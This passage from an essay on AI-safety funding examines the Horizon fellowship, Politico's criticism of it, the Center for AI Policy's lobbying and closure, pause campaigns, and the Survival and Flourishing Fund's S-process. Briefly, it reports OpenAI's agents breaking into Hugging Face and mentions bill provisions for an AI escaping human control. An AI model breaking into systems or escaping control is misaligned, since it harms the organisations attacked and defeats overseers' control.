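Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, whether from a job, a degree or self-study, and doesn't require policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 class, which describes the later stages.

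From January to March, fellows train remotely while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host, which can be a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. Fellows decide where to apply, and Horizon introduces them to hosts and prepares them for interviews. Nearly all of them find a place. Most stay for a year and may renew. Junior fellows go only to think tanks and stay for six months. The host directs all their work.

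Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. It has just added the senior level, which is for people with about 12 years of experience. With allowances for benefits and professional development, a mid-level fellow costs about $150,000 a year before Horizon's own expenses. That is more than five times the $27,000 figure for a MATS place, which is uncertain, but it pays for a year of work for the host.

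Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page on a grant-search site, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them, but both pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show who chose to give it.

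The first class had 15 fellows, all working on AI or biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy. By 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni. TechCongress, a similar programme that places technologists only in Congress, had placed 140 by its 11th year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. TechCongress says that two-thirds of its graduates have moved into public service or non-profits, though the two figures may not count the same things. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment, Founders Pledge found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

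As with MATS, the harder question is how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes a fellow, Brian O'Neil, who had already left biotech start-ups for a master's degree in biological threats because he wanted to move towards policy. Horizon probably helped him get a better job sooner, but it didn't turn him towards government.

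### The most general grant of all

A donor to Horizon does not choose what the fellows work on, whereas a funder of evaluations chooses which abilities to test and a funder of chip research chooses a mechanism. The fellow picks the host, the host sets the work, and the fellow can take any job afterwards. One fellow could help to write a bill while another, funded by the same gift, helps to defeat it. The donor is betting that a government with more people who understand the technology will better handle whatever danger appears.

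The arrangement also suits Good Ventures, which declines some right-of-centre policy grants but can fund a fellow who then works under a Republican senator. In 2024, Muehlhauser cited Horizon's fellows as people with Good Ventures funding who regularly work with Republicans. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

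Some choices remain, though, including which subjects to cover. Horizon recruits for AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk staff fund work on the first two. TechCongress fellows have worked on a wider range of subjects. One, in the office of the Speaker of the House, worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report. Another worked on a research programme for small businesses. A donor who only wanted to help a Congress short of technical staff would have little reason to prefer Horizon's subjects.

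The branch of government matters too, because an expert in an agency can make the executive better at using AI as well as regulating it, whereas an expert on a congressional committee can help oversee the executive. Funder B in the worked example, who fears power concentration most, should therefore prefer placements in Congress. Funder A, who fears loss of control most, might prefer the Commerce Department, where the government's testing staff work. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people only in the executive branch. A general donation helps fund all of these, so a donor who prefers one branch would have to ask for a particular track.

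### The Politico investigation

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

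Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, companies to which Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that was only nominally separate.

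Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not send fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He also denied that there was a conflict of interest, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than small start-ups.

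The best evidence against the denial was an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That wording was no longer on Horizon's page when Politico looked. Both the document and the denial can be accurate, because a programme can choose people who care about a question without asking what they think the answer is. But people who think the question is foolish are less likely to apply, so the early classes probably leaned towards the funder's concerns without anyone screening for them. Horizon may now draw a broader pool of applicants, since a state university's careers service advertises the fellowship.

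Politico showed that fellows had access, but it didn't identify a clause or a vote that any of them changed. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that mainly subsidises chip-making. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. All these offices had a reason to play down how much they relied on staff paid by someone else.

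Horizon's main defence, that the host directs the work, is strongest for Congress, because a senator who dislikes a fellow's ideas can ignore them. It is weaker for think tanks. Politico found Horizon fellows at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Two senior people at Horizon had worked at the Georgetown centre. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND and also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. At either think tank, the same donor could be funding a fellow's salary, the supervisor and the people who arranged the placement.

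Later attacks came from the right. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has found that a small circle of donors provided much of the money behind hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation. Sacks wasn't writing about Horizon in particular. Raji had feared that Open Philanthropy's network would protect the big AI companies, while Sacks believed that the same donors were turning the public against AI. Both inferred a shared purpose from shared funding, but funding alone doesn't establish what its recipients think.

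### Neutral, captured or too cautious

Even critics of the network accept one of the defenders' points, that Washington has too few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need permanent experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, who argues that governments often "don't know what questions to ask". An office that turns down a fellow will probably rely on a lobbyist's briefing or have nobody to ask. This is a good reason to want fellows of some kind, but it doesn't show that one group of donors should supply so many of them.

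Raji and Stretton's worry applies even if nobody gives the fellows orders. Staff decide which experts a senator meets, which risks go at the top of a memo and which objections sound serious. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might give AI only one burst of attention. If he is right, fellows who put catastrophic risks first could use up attention that other harms need, even if they all argue honestly and disagree about the remedy.

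People who want strong rules soon have almost the opposite complaint. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has argued that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for one because it could cost them influence with AI companies. The same caution could affect a fellowship. A fellow needs an offer from a host, and a candidate who opens the interview by calling for a halt to frontier AI will probably get fewer offers than one who wants to help with whatever comes up. The fellow then spends a year on the host's priorities, often hoping for a permanent job. Horizon defends itself by citing features such as the host's control over the work, but those features would also produce cautious officials.

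These critics gained some support in 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz describes how lawmakers rushed to learn about AI after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI and argues openly that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, said that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then about six lawmakers joined what had begun as a meeting with one representative, and they asked how much time was left and what to do. His blunt warnings evidently didn't drive them away. But the break-in and the resignation had already alarmed Congress, and in polling that Mowshowitz cites, voters still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. Those lawmakers' offices also need someone who can turn an answer into a bill, and Horizon trains people to do that.

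The value of a fellowship to a funder also depends on how soon the funder expects dangerous AI. People who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will start work in the summer of 2027, and most will finish their first year in 2028 and have real authority some years after that. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 would do better to fund the senior and rapid-response programmes than a class of junior staff, whichever threat is real. If the funder expects AGI in the 2040s, there is time for a 25-year-old to become a committee's staff director.

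### Evidence from what alumni do

The competing judgements lead to different expectations about Horizon's alumni.

| Judgement | What alumni would do if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talent is neutral | Split over bills in about the same proportions as other technical staff | Alumni agree where similar staff are divided |
| Funders' priorities travel with the fellows | Bring up catastrophic risks, and back the funder's preferred rules, even in offices with other interests | Many alumni openly oppose those rules |
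| The programme produces cautious officials | Draft modest measures and rarely criticise an employer in public | Alumni lead the push for binding limits on AI companies |

The clearest record of Horizon fellows' policy work is on export controls. The Washington Examiner found Horizon profiles of two fellows who had worked on them. One supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied how far they could reduce combined AI and biological risks at the Commerce Department's export bureau. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

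This is weak support for the claim about funders' priorities. Open Philanthropy had paid for research on enforcing such controls, but people in those jobs work on export controls whoever pays them. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Rahul Hebbar, who was also working on the subject at House Foreign Affairs. The Commerce fellow's topic is slightly better evidence, because the funder is particularly concerned with the overlap of AI and biology, and an export official might not have chosen it.

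Federal preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws, would be a better test because people who fear the same dangers disagree about it. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, describes a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened CAISI, the government's testing body. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, but Leicht liked it and argues that they have committed too heavily to one strategy. A funder who fears loss of control could reasonably accept that deal, while one who fears power concentration has more reason to refuse, since it would leave fewer governments able to check the companies or Washington.

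According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. That might satisfy much of the opposition, which would make the test less useful for telling people's views apart.

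There seems to be no public record of where any Horizon alumni stand on preemption, so it is unclear whether they disagree about it. The nine-to-six split between Republican and Democratic offices doesn't show their positions, because the FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party and the opposing coalition also includes people from both. Congressional aides write in their members' names, so an alumnus could draft an amendment without leaving any public record of it. Alumni at think tanks are easier to follow. The Washington Examiner, in an article mostly critical of Horizon, acknowledged that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against overly burdensome regulation. These fellows disagree with Horizon's original funder about the danger itself, which is a deeper disagreement than one over a bill, but a few essays don't show how common their view is.

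A record of positions would also need a comparison group. If 70% of technical staff in Congress supported some rule and 13 of Horizon's 15 congressional fellows did, the fellows would look like a bloc, but 15 staff picked at random would include at least 13 supporters about one time in eight. With 100 alumni, a proportion that high would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Horizon now has enough fellows and alumni for a useful survey, and anonymous answers would protect those who still work for a member of Congress. It could ask its own alumni and, if TechCongress agreed, that programme's alumni the same questions about preemption, licensing and export controls. Horizon has a reason to hesitate, because if most of its alumni favoured strict rules, Sacks could quote the figure.

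## Direct advocacy: the Center for AI Policy and groups that call for a pause

An advocacy group has to say publicly which laws it favours, because its job is to persuade lawmakers to pass them, whereas a Horizon fellow may never do so. The group's funders therefore take a position on what the danger is, and usually on when it will arrive, since a funder who expects catastrophe in five years has no use for a campaign that needs ten.

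Open Philanthropy said it preferred training and basic research partly because it was uncertain on both points. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* adds another reason, "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, speeding up AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. Open Philanthropy wrote that such doubts often led it not to prioritise a goal. Anyone unsure whether faster AI would be good must also be unsure about slower AI, so the same reasoning counts against a campaign for a pause.

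### What CAIP asked Congress to do

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and grew into a lobbying group of ten. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that the group worried most about biological weapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) and gradual disempowerment.

CAIP published a complete draft bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors. The most advanced general-purpose systems would need an outside audit, and a small federal office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. People who had together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. If an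 AI system began to escape human control, the government could immediately use emergency powers that Congress had defined in advance.

The bill covers so many dangers that a donor might have seen a gift to CAIP as another general grant. But it would also let the federal government stop a company's product and intervene in an emergency, which a funder who fears a coup may not want. CAIP had considered this. Green-Lowe argued that a government with no plan might overreact, for example by nationalising all advanced AI, and that limits written beforehand would make that less likely. Funders A and B in the worked example could easily disagree about whether those limits would hold against a president who wanted to ignore them.

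CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits if countries could agree on one and enforce it. But when his staff raised the idea, congressional aides gave them blank stares and soon ended the meetings. When they talked about mandatory audits, aides invited them back. He also argued that the bill would prepare for a pause, because the government has no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to enforce a pause.

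His answer to worries about China depends on a particular threat model. If either country builds a misaligned superintelligence, he wrote, both lose, so neither gains by cutting corners. This is persuasive to people who think such a system would probably escape control, but much less so to people who expect the winner of the race to control it and fear what a dictatorship would do with it. Green-Lowe also argued that the bill's security rules would widen America's lead by slowing the leak of technology to China, which appeals to different people than his first argument does.

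In two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed, in what Green-Lowe called a historically unproductive Congress. A former staff member wrote in a post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, that the most straightforward answer about CAIP's impact is "we don't really know".

### How the money ran out

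In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe found hiring harder than fundraising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once. By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang had all turned down Green-Lowe's requests for money. CAIP laid off its staff and stopped work that summer. In its last normal week, it finished an estimate of what the bill would cost government and industry, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

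Green-Lowe thought CAIP's reputation among funders had quietly collapsed without good reason. The former staff member came to place more of the blame on CAIP, which had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early. Several people who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general hostility to advocacy.

Green-Lowe had argued that Congress would act only after a disaster or a mass movement, and that the reason to pay lobbyists beforehand was to have a bill and working relationships ready. About a year after CAIP closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and lawmakers rushed to learn about AI. At its stated budget, keeping CAIP open until then would have cost less than $2 million. That spending looks better in hindsight than it did in 2025, and nobody can say whether a group with CAIP's problems would have used the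 opportunity well.

### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

*An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) is a series of seven posts in which Green-Lowe argues that AI safety funders pay for too much research and too little persuasion. From public staff lists, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He thinks this is backwards because governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, and a small number of advocates can use only so much of it.

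He also lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has turned into detailed legislation. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act shows how few advocates there were. The bill offered $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, a cheap and fairly uncontroversial measure against misuse, yet its sponsors listed only one group, CAIP, as an endorser.

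Green-Lowe's count leaves out his own staff of ten because they were about to lose their jobs, and including them lowers the ratio to 3.1. It also leaves out British researchers whose work applies to America, and including them would raise it. A more serious objection is that a ratio of people is weak evidence of the value of the next dollar. Research that found out whether a proposed law would do good or harm would be worth far more than support work, partly because federal laws last. On average, Congress fully repeals fewer than one per two-year session.

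Green-Lowe replies that this research is already complete and that the best current proposals are clearly beneficial. This is the main point of disagreement between him and a funder such as Open Philanthropy. The former staff member suggests writing an expiry date into the law, which would partly get around the disagreement.

The post-mortem found that under 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Its author was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%, and someone who knew the field guessed 2.5%. At 2.5%, direct advocacy would receive roughly $20 million of a total of perhaps $800 million a year.

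Green-Lowe attributes the imbalance to the grantmakers' backgrounds as researchers. He examined the public biographies of staff at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF) and found the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates. The result depends on how he weighted people. He found one person with clear advocacy experience, split five borderline cases evenly between the two groups, and counted ten people with minor political experience as 15% of an advocate each. The ratio is about two to one if all the borderline cases count as advocates, and fifteen to one if only the clear cases count. Some of the borderline cases were unfilled jobs at Longview. He left out SFF's anonymous evaluators and the outside experts whom grantmakers consult.

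One commenter answered that Open Philanthropy talks to many people with policy experience and had more or less co-founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The commenter added that the relevant teams had about ten people, and that requiring every skill in-house would make hiring nearly impossible. Green-Lowe replied that think-tank staff mostly write papers, and that he meant people who had run campaigns or lobbied politicians. Another commenter thought an employee's advice would be more useful than an outsider's, because an employee knows both politics and the funder's aims. A grantmaker who read a draft warned that public complaints could put off the experts Green-Lowe wanted funders to recruit.

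The funders had already begun to hire policy staff. Open Philanthropy advertised on a job board for one or two *(Senior) Policy Advisors* from a range of political backgrounds, and expected those who made grants to direct $10 million to $30 million. It did not expect them to have to register as lobbyists, so the job was more to evaluate and support advocates than to be one. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* role is similar and includes building relationships with advocates across the political spectrum. Green-Lowe welcomed the change but thought it too small and too late, since Open Philanthropy's new expert started shortly after it had turned down CAIP.

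His last complaint was that funders don't write down how they score applications. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested to him that funders compare projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowered the chance by 0.01% would be worth 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to make correctly and that grantmakers had to rely on qualitative judgement. Even a bad estimate would have been useful here, because estimating the micro-dooms averted by a lobbying group requires stating which catastrophe it might avert and how soon.

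### Why they refused

Green-Lowe published the refusals he received. Open Philanthropy told him that it thought highly of CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record too weak. It also mentioned that it sets an especially high bar for groups of CAIP's legal type. Longview said only that it knew of better opportunities, and more of them than its donors could afford. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund found political advocacy unpromising in general. Another manager feared that CAIP was blurring the problem of unreliable AI with the problem of AI that kills everyone, and would give up its honesty for influence. Green-Lowe sent that manager three articles in which CAIP had stated its fears openly.

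None of these funders cited a different ranking of the dangers when they refused, and CAIP's list was close to what they already worried about, so this explanation has the least evidence. A disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive is more plausible. The former staff member thought many funders were acting as if it were decades away, though a funder who expects it soon might also decide that Congress is too slow to help.

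The legal explanation is more concrete. Under American tax law, gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group such as CAIP can lobby freely and endorse candidates, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to such groups at all, which by the post-mortem's estimate makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them. These rules explain some refusals. They also partly explain Open Philanthropy's, since it cited the less favourable tax treatment as one reason why money for such groups was scarce and its bar so high. They can't fully explain that refusal, because Good Ventures had made a significant contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) group.

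| Funder | Publicly listed support for 501(c)(4) advocacy, as of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CAIP, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and others |
| Open Philanthropy | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Future of Life Institute | Encode, although it has its own advocacy arm |
| Founders Pledge | None, because it excludes these groups |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None |
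| Longview Philanthropy | None, though it doesn't list most of its grants |

Reputation may have mattered too. A government-relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought press coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. Another commenter thought this was a bad reason to withdraw, arguing that advocates who stay quiet to gain access are ignored when they finally say what they mean.

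Other commenters suspected that financial ties influenced the funders' decisions. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to its president. The commenter who raised this believed both men were sincere but suspected that their ties biased them towards seeing the companies' success as good. Tallinn does not fit this theory well, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still funded CAIP. The former staff member doubted that profit played a role and guessed that some major funders simply have more faith that AI companies will behave responsibly. If so, that is a central disagreement, and years of funding fellowships and benchmarks would never have forced anyone to discuss it.

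The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that the main disagreement was about politics. That group has the largest team working on the issue in Washington, covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones, and employs experienced policy staff. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for lobbying, but wanted it done by people it considered skilled who framed the danger more broadly than CAIP did.

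### Who pays for calls to pause

Groups that call for a pause ask funders to commit themselves further. PauseAI US wants a global treaty that bans the development of AGI and superintelligence until people know how to keep them safe. By 2025 it had more than 15 local groups, had held over 100 meetings with policymakers, and was seeking funding. A commenter on the post-mortem noted that SFF funds PauseAI but gave no amount. SFF's 2025 round also gave $4.9 million for policy advocacy and campaigning to five groups, including MIRI. Open Philanthropy's public list of advocacy grants included no pause group.

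This is probably the clearest difference between the two funders, and it fits what each has published. Tallinn has said that he wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, and he funded people who demand them. Open Philanthropy declined to, having described its doubts about whether such goals would do more good than harm. Not all of SFF's evaluators shared Tallinn's confidence about politics. One who reviewed CAIP admitted that they knew little about Washington and mostly deferred to people who worked there.

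Small donors could in principle fill the gap, but the pause movement is hard for an outsider to judge. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US split bitterly in 2026. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sided with PauseAI Global but told American readers they could also join PauseAI US or a smaller group called StopTheRace.

MIRI is collecting names for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up. This kind of promise, called an assurance contract, lets people commit without the risk of marching almost alone. It also gives funders a public measure of support, which they rarely get from advocacy.

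### "Pace the frontier"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agreed with the phrase, and employees of AI companies titled a letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Two years earlier, a funder who paid for a campaign to slow AI was opposing the whole industry. A year before the essay, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had avoided asking for a pause because asking for one ended meetings.

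The agreement is narrower than the phrase suggests. Amodei's three steps are embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised the first, but an evaluator's report that a company is going too fast may not slow it down. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments.

Some employees don't expect their companies to keep even these promises without pressure. Pamela Mishkin has organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across the major companies, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to form a safety-focused trade union. Either could be a good investment for a funder who wants companies to slow down, though staff who depend on company shares may want a gentler slowdown than PauseAI does.

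Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had Project Tailwind as its main offer to founders at the time. Better safety methods would be useful with or without a slowdown, so it could offer the money without deciding whether it wanted a slowdown. Alexander wrote that billionaires had covered most of the obvious needs, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't take certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors.

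### Political money and Leicht's portfolio

Wealthy employees of AI companies could change this because individuals, unlike foundations, can give to candidates and political action committees (PACs), which raise money for elections. These gifts aren't tax-deductible and don't exempt the donor from capital gains tax, as a reader pointed out in a correction to Transformer.

Leicht thinks the field isn't ready for this money because only a handful of advocacy groups can absorb it and most of them follow the same strategy. His main example is their response to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which he thought would bring real gains in safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the PAC network Public First and had received the careful funder's one listed advocacy grant, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements linked the draft's limits on state laws to murders and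 school shootings and did not mention its safety rules.

In Leicht's account, the safety groups made two bets. One is that a better bill will be possible later, as states pass laws and voters come to care more about AI. The other is an alliance with child-safety groups, unions and populists to defeat a ban on state AI laws, though those allies would never accept limits on state law in exchange for rules on frontier AI. He finds both bets reasonable but objects that nobody is placing the opposite ones, so a politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy may expect attack ads for proposing a compromise. New donors will then either keep their money or give it to existing groups, making those groups more dominant. He recommends more organisations and more PACs, to reach both parties and represent the range of views that donors hold.

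Leicht wanted the draft to get a more serious hearing, so he has a reason to want a second camp. Diversifying is also less obviously good in politics than in research. If donors pay one group to pass a bill and another to defeat it, part of the money cancels out, as in Ord's example of the two gun charities. This argument is weaker when nobody yet knows which bill will come up for a vote, and funding a few extra groups with friends in each party might be an inexpensive precaution. But someone still has to decide which groups to fund, and if a fund backs every camp, it is unclear what the fund wants from Congress.

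Bringing in more people will widen the disagreement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has shut out the public and may have to give up some control over its message. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that people now feel economic worries but can still believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. A larger movement would have more power, but many of its members would want job protection, which a treaty on training runs doesn't provide.

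### What "slower" would mean to each funder

The worked example shows how two funders could both endorse a slowdown and want different laws. Suppose a campaign for "slower AI" could end in either of two laws, again with invented values per dollar:

| Law | If loss of control is real | If misuse is real | If power concentration is real | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
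| One agency can halt the largest training runs | 12 | 2 | −4 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Each stronger system waits until legislators have publicly reviewed who will control it | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3.95 | 5.95 |

Each funder prefers one of these laws to the general grant, which is worth 5. If each assumes that the campaign supports the law that funder prefers, both will give and believe they share a position. If the campaign then settles on the first law, B will have funded something it values at 1.3, and would have done better to fund evaluations.

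Other readings of "slower" would divide funders further. A funder who fears misuse may want only a few months between training and release, so that companies can fix vulnerable software. One who fears gradual disempowerment cares about how fast employers and governments hand over decisions, which could continue for years with existing models even if all training stopped. A funder who fears power concentration might see coordination among the leading companies as part of the danger, since firms that agree on a pace may also agree to keep others out.

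Company leaders will now say they support slowing AI development, and funders can openly pay for advocacy of it, but this support doesn't yet commit them to the same policy. Funders could find out how far they agree by asking each group that seeks money for this advocacy three questions: who would decide to slow development, what evidence would allow it to speed up again, and whether the limit would cover governments and systems that companies use only internally. CAIP's bill at least named the office that could block a release and the failed audit that would justify blocking it, so a funder could see what it was being asked to support and could decline.

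## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of recording disagreement

Each person who evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) must state in numbers how valuable they think an applicant is. SFF then recommends grants without first requiring the evaluators to agree.

### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process. The S stands for "simulation", and Jaan Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator in three rounds, wrote a detailed account of his first, in 2021, when the evaluators allocated $9.6 million. Later rounds have followed the same outline:

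1. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant, a quick payment that one of several trusted "speculators" can approve. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. The funder chooses the evaluators. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance. Evaluators declare their conflicts of interest and can't fund an organisation if they have one.
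3. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how the value of another dollar falls as the organisation receives more. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would do no good, and the shape of the curve in between. They also drew one for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for returning the money to the funder.
4. Software simulates what each evaluator would do with a budget. In 2021 the simulated evaluators took turns giving $1,000 to whichever organisation they valued most at that point, until the money ran out.
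5. The evaluators discuss the result and revise their curves. The software points out where they differ most, and in 2021 they voted on which differences to discuss. The curves are final after the last meeting.
6. The funder draws curves too, but for the evaluators, showing how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar. These curves set the evaluators' budgets. The funder can still change the final amounts or make other grants.

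The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the S-process to favour organisations that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. If the evaluators voted instead, the Fund would support whatever most of them approved of.

### An illustrative round

Suppose two evaluators, C and D, have $2 million each. Both value a shared organisation at 10 − 5s units of good per dollar, where s is the total it has received in millions of dollars. Each also values a different specialised organisation at 8 − 2x units per dollar, where x is the total that organisation has received in millions of dollars, and places no value on the other evaluator's specialised organisation.

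C and D both start with the shared organisation, because they value its first dollar at 10 and their favourites' first dollar at 8. Once it has $400,000, its next dollar is also worth 8, so they start giving to their favourites as well. The money runs out when all the values have fallen to 5, with $1 million given to the shared organisation and $1.5 million to each favourite. Although C and D agree about where the first dollar should go, three-quarters of the money goes to organisations they disagree about.

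Other rules would divide the same $4 million differently:

| Rule | Shared organisation | C's favourite | D's favourite | Unspent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-process | $1 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
| Average of the two evaluators' values | $1.45 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | None |
| Both evaluators must approve | $2 million | None | None | $2 million |

Under the last rule, the shared organisation gets money until another dollar would do no good, and nothing else qualifies.

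The software never has to compare C's numbers with D's, so it doesn't matter if C scores generously. This is useful because evaluators' numbers don't mean the same thing. Mowshowitz thought the organisations he was comparing differed in value by factors of 10 or 100, but nobody entered numbers that far apart, and the curves worked more like rankings.

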